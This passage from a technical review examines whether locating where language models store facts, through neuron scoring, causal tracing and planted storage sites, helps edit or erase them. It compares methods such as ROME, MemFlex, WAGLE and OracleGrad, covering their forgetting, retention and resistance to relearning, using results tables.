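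| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

Precision was equally low for birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences, where only OracleGrad scored above 0.516. A method can therefore suppress an answer very effectively without concentrating its changes on the weights that learned it. In the 7B model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad on every measure in the table except precision. But after MemFlex, the model gave almost no probability to the full answers it was supposed to keep, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad.

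These scores are weaker evidence of how good the methods are than they seem, because chance-level precision was very hard to avoid. The gradient for a weight depends on the activation entering it and the gradient at its output. Neither depends on whether the weight belonged to the planted 15%, so a gradient step changes planted weights and their neighbours in much the same way. AlphaEdit changes whole matrices in a few broad patterns, which can't match a random scatter of individual weights. Boglioni and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect the effects of masked training in the weights, and it barely beat guessing.

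### Recovering the forgotten details

If unlearning leaves the planted weights mostly intact, further training might bring the details back. Boglioni and colleagues tested this by training the last two layers of each edited model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorized. They then prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once.

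The attack recovered many email addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after OracleGrad. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise unlearning erases information instead of hiding it. The other results are less clear. SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences, despite their very different precision. In the 7B model, the attack recovered no phone numbers after MemFlex, which had a precision of 0.500.

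OracleGrad differs from the other methods in how it trains as well as in which weights it trains. To isolate the benefit of knowing the storage site, Boglioni and colleagues would need to run the same training on a random 15% of the weights, but they report no such control. The control matters because random selections can do surprisingly well, as they did in the WAGLE experiments.

### How well planted sites represent natural ones

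The main objection to all these tests is that ordinary training may not store information in sites like the planted ones. Ordinary training changes the most active neurons most, whereas Chang and colleagues chose neurons at random, including many that were nearly inactive on the sentence. They also trained only the value vectors, on one sentence at a time, without the billions of other tokens used in ordinary training. LACUNA mixes the profiles with ordinary text, but its scattered weights are even less like the sites that neuron-scoring methods are meant to find. Boglioni and colleagues themselves note that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized.

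LACUNA's precision score would be almost meaningless for methods that select whole neurons, because zeroing the best neurons would score about the same as zeroing the worst. Suppose each neuron has 768 output weights, as in the smaller BERT, and the knowledge is planted in a random 15% of all weights. Nearly every neuron would then have between 95 and 135 planted weights, with an average of about 115.

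Boglioni and colleagues planted profiles in individual weights because this makes no assumptions about a model's architecture. In preliminary tests, they also planted profiles in whole feed-forward neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized them about as well. It would therefore be fairly easy to test DEPN directly by planting phone numbers in whole neurons and then running it. This would show whether DEPN finds those neurons, and whether its vote across people tends to select neurons that hold the numbers or neurons that help with digits in general.

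For now, Chang and colleagues' results are the closest available test of Knowledge Neurons and DEPN. Their planted sites differ from natural ones in ways that could raise or lower the scores. Concentrating a sentence in few neurons makes it easier to find, while including inactive neurons makes a full score harder to reach. The 29% that integrated gradients recovered in Pythia-6.9B is therefore a poor estimate of how much of a naturally stored fact it would find. The comparison between methods is more reliable because they all searched for the same neurons. The learned masks' advantage also doesn't depend on the planting, since they erased naturally memorized passages more effectively than integrated gradients did.

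## Whether finding the neurons helps to edit or erase

Knowledge Neurons and DEPN both find neurons and then edit them, on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Several later studies tested this assumption. The earliest examined causal tracing, the localization method behind ROME.

### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find which of a model's internal vectors carry a fact. It has three steps:

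1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Record the probability of "Seattle" and all the internal vectors.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the subject is. Run the model again and record the lower probability.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one internal vector from step 1. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

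Repeating step 3 at every layer and position gives a map of where restoring a vector helps most. The tracing effect is the share of the loss that returns:

effect = (P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy)

In GPT-J, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one vector raised it to 40%, the effect would be 0.43. Restoring one layer usually has a small effect, so researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) also describes a "severed" version, which holds the feed-forward outputs at their noisy values to separate their contribution from that of attention.

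Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the best vector at the last token of the subject raised it to 19.5%, recovering about 60% of the loss. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall the fact while the model processes the subject. The Knowledge Neurons score doesn't cover the subject's position.

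ROME therefore edits a feed-forward layer at the last token of the subject. Suppose the layer's output there is m = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. ROME searches for an output m* that would make the model give the new answer, then changes every value vector:

vᵢ ← vᵢ + uᵢ(m* − m), where a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ = 1

The new output is m + (m* − m) = m*. For example, if two neurons have activations 2 and 1, u could be 0.4 and 0.2. ROME sets u using activations on other text, so that the edit changes outputs for other subjects as little as possible. It edits the same layer for every fact, layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J, because tracing identifies that layer on average.

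### Editing layers that tracing doesn't pick

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best on facts that tracing places in the edited layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact and used ROME to edit it at nine different layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well away from layer 6, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

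The edits at layer 6 still achieved, on average, 99% of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect at layer 6 was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect there. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, and from both together. They did this for several kinds of edit, including erasure, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. The table includes MEMIT, a version of ROME that spreads the edit over several layers.

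| Goal of the edit | Method | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a new answer | ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Erase the answer | ROME | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Erase the answer | MEMIT | 92.5% | 1.9% | 92.5% |
| Erase the answer | Fine-tuning one layer | 64.3% | 2.8% | 64.6% |
| Give the correct answer despite the noise | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

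The researchers designed the edit in the last row to resemble tracing as closely as possible, and it has little practical use. Even with this edit, tracing added only 3.2 percentage points.

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from ROME's failure at the last layer. The erasure results are more relevant to privacy, and the choice of layer left more variation unexplained for fine-tuning, but tracing added almost nothing in either case.

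The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. It held again when tracing was replaced with a test that sets feed-forward outputs to zero and measures the drop in the answer's probability. Of the paper's tests, this is the closest to the Knowledge Neurons score, although it zeroes whole layers at the subject instead of single neurons at the blank.

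None of these experiments compares neurons within a layer. Pan and colleagues made that comparison when they tested FiNE against random neurons. In their test, the choice of neurons mainly affected how well an edit carried over to other names for the subject.

### Why a successful edit doesn't prove storage

ROME's formula partly explains this. The layer's new output is m* regardless of what its value vectors contained before, so the edit can succeed in a layer that stored nothing about the fact.

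Suppose an early layer adds 4 to the score for "Dublin" whenever the prompt asks for Ireland's capital, and "Dublin" and "Cork" otherwise have equal scores. The model answers "Dublin" with a probability of 98%. If a later layer that had no effect on either word is then edited to add 8 to "Cork", the model answers "Cork" with a probability of 98%, but the early layer still adds 4 to "Dublin". Undoing the edit would bring the old answer back, and anyone who could read the model's internal vectors between the two layers would find "Dublin" there.

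Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation: an edit in one layer overrides information that the model gathers in other layers. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Hochman and colleagues, who found alternative routes for recalling most facts, suggest that an edit works if it changes a step that recall depends on, whether or not that step stores anything.

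The same objection applies to experiments that confirm a location by editing it, and Hase and colleagues cite Knowledge Neurons as an example. Such an experiment doesn't show that the location is necessary, that it is the best one to edit, or that an edit elsewhere would fail. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2024) gives an example from work on steering models toward true answers. The edits seemed to be strong evidence for a location, but when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each site, edits at randomly chosen sites could work too.

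### Erasing from a known location

It might be possible to replace an answer without finding where the model stores the old one, but erasing an answer seems more likely to require finding it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictional authors. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, they selected 10% of the value vectors and trained only those to forget a tenth of the facts. They compared random selection with three scoring methods: WAGLE, MemFlex, and the activation score that Chang and colleagues had tested on planted sentences.

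A method can look good simply because it stops early, before it has damaged the rest of the model. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues blended the weights of the original and trained models in different proportions, which gave a range of models from no forgetting to nearly complete forgetting. They then used two measures:

- The area under the curve of forgetting against retention. Both depend on how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word.
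- TOFU's forget-quality score at the point where the model still has 95% of its original utility. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Value vectors trained | Llama, area | Llama, forget quality | OLMo, area | OLMo, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation score | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
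| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection did best in every column. This conflicts with Jia and colleagues' results on the same benchmark, where WAGLE preserved other abilities much better than random selection did. Lee and colleagues had adapted WAGLE to score whole value vectors, so they also ran it in its original form, which scores individual weights. Random selection was still better, with a forget quality of −11.40 compared with −13.54 for WAGLE.

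The scoring methods might simply have picked the wrong neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues chose the storage site themselves:

1. Train the whole model on the facts it should keep.
2. Pick 10% of the value vectors at random and train only those on the facts it will later have to forget.
3. Train the model to forget those facts by changing either the same value vectors or a different random 10%.

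They did this five times with each of four unlearning methods. The table gives the area under the curve:

| Unlearning method | Llama, true site | Llama, other site | OLMo, true site | OLMo, other site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Across both measures, the true site did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance. None of the differences was statistically significant. A small advantage could go undetected in five runs, but a large one would have shown up.

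Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of weights. That is true of the outputs they measured, but it doesn't mean the information is gone. When they trained the other site, they kept the true site frozen, so every value vector that stored the facts was unchanged. The model had learned to override those vectors, much as the later layer overrode "Dublin" in the example above.

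The size of the site also matters. Ten percent of Llama-3.1-8B's value vectors is about 46,000, spread over all 32 layers, so training has many ways to compensate for a poor choice of neurons. DEPN zeroes a much smaller share of neurons and does no training, so its results depend more on which neurons it selects.

### Editing the stage where the model looks up the fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) accept that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that other kinds of localization work better. Causal tracing identifies components that affect the output, but many of these may only extract and format a fact that earlier layers have already looked up. If an edit changes only the extraction, a question in another format might still elicit the original fact.

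They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward weights in those layers, so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 chosen athletes. For comparison, they edited the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing or at random, and also fine-tuned the whole model.

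All the edits used prompts of the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". When Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions, only the lookup edit carried over well. After that edit, the model gave the new answer at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than after the others.

They also tried to reverse the edits. They retrained each model on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half:

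| Where they had edited | Forgotten facts that returned |
|---|---|
| Components chosen by causal tracing | up to 63% |
| Lookup layers | about 20% |

The retraining data did not include the tested athletes, so any correct answers above chance must come from information the edit left behind. This test is much closer to what erasing private data requires than checking whether the answer's probability fell.

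Classifiers trained on the internal vectors gave similar results. They could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits based on tracing, but much less often after the lookup edit. However, this comparison partly favours the lookup edit, because Guo and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to choose which layers to edit. The multiple-choice and retraining tests don't have this problem.

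The retraining result comes from one task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, the facts came back easily after any edit, since relearning half of the players reveals the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, a more varied set of facts, nothing came back after any edit. The lookup edit still did best there on multiple-choice and reworded questions. For CounterFact, the researchers found the lookup layers differently, by first identifying the components that act directly on the answer and then the feed-forward layers that contribute most through those components.

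The method selects whole layers, so it supports editing at the right stage of processing but doesn't identify which neurons within those layers matter.

### Locations that change during training

Even an accurate location may not stay accurate if the edit involves further training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on one task while trying to preserve another, and repeatedly measured which connections between components mattered. They added up the changes in each connection's effect on the output. These are results for Mistral-7B, with the distances multiplied by 100,000:

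| Task | Change in attention | Change in feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated name | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Facts from FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Facts from zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Attention changed two to three times as much as the feed-forward layers. Part of the gap may come from the measure, because the paper's formula sums over connections, and each block has 32 attention heads but only one feed-forward layer. But on a task about choosing "he" or "she", which the model could already do well, the feed-forward layers changed slightly more than attention.

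Chen and colleagues argue that this explains why localization seems to help with unlearning facts, which rely mainly on feed-forward layers, but not with skills that rely on attention. They compared unlearning hazardous biology with unlearning the repeated-name task:

| What the model unlearned | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
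| Biology | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Located beforehand | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated names | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Repeated names | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Repeated names | Located beforehand | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Locating the components beat random selection by about two points for biology and by less than one point for repeated names. This pattern fits the explanation, but even the larger advantage is small.

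To test whether locating the components after training would help, they fine-tuned a model without restrictions, found the components that mattered in the fine-tuned model, then went back to the original model and trained only those. On arithmetic, this improved accuracy on both the target task and the one they wanted to preserve. The method is impractical because it requires training the model once just to find which components to train, but the result suggests that predicting which components will matter after training would be worthwhile.

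Chen and colleagues also compared existing methods on arithmetic to see which came closest to predicting the change. The total change in connections was 1.29 with DEPN's selection and 1.31 with WAGLE's. With CLUE, which selects components from circuits, it was 1.27 when the circuit came from gradients and 1.55 when it came from a trained mask. They infer that gradients give some "foresight" about which components will matter after training.

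That inference is weak. A smaller change in connections doesn't show that a method predicted the change. The gradient-based version of CLUE was also no more accurate at arithmetic than the mask version (73% and 74%). The task to be preserved was a four-option multiple-choice test, and all the methods scored 22% to 26% on it, about the same as guessing. The experiment also fine-tuned the components that DEPN selected, whereas DEPN only switches neurons off.

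### What would reconcile these results

The studies measured different outcomes. Hase and colleagues mostly tested whether a model gives a new answer, Lee and colleagues measured how much it forgets for a given loss of other abilities, and Guo and colleagues tested whether the old answer can return. If changes in many places can override a fact but only changes where it is stored can remove it, location should matter little for the first two outcomes and a lot for the third. LACUNA gives this explanation limited support, since Boglioni and colleagues found that fewer email addresses resurfaced when unlearning targeted the place where they were stored.

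The results of Lee and Guo could also both be right, since the two studies compared different kinds of location. Lee and colleagues spread both of their sites across all the layers, so even the "wrong" site included thousands of value vectors in whatever layers look up facts. The stage of processing could therefore matter even if the choice of neurons within it doesn't.

An experiment that combined the two designs could separate these explanations. Researchers could plant facts in some of the value vectors in the lookup layers, then make the model unlearn those facts by training the planted vectors, other vectors in the same layers, or vectors in later layers. They would then retrain each model on half of the forgotten facts and test it on the other half. If the tested facts stayed forgotten no matter which vectors in the lookup layers had been used for unlearning, finding the right layers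 would be enough. DEPN's approach needs a stronger result, in which the facts stay forgotten only when the edit changes the planted vectors.
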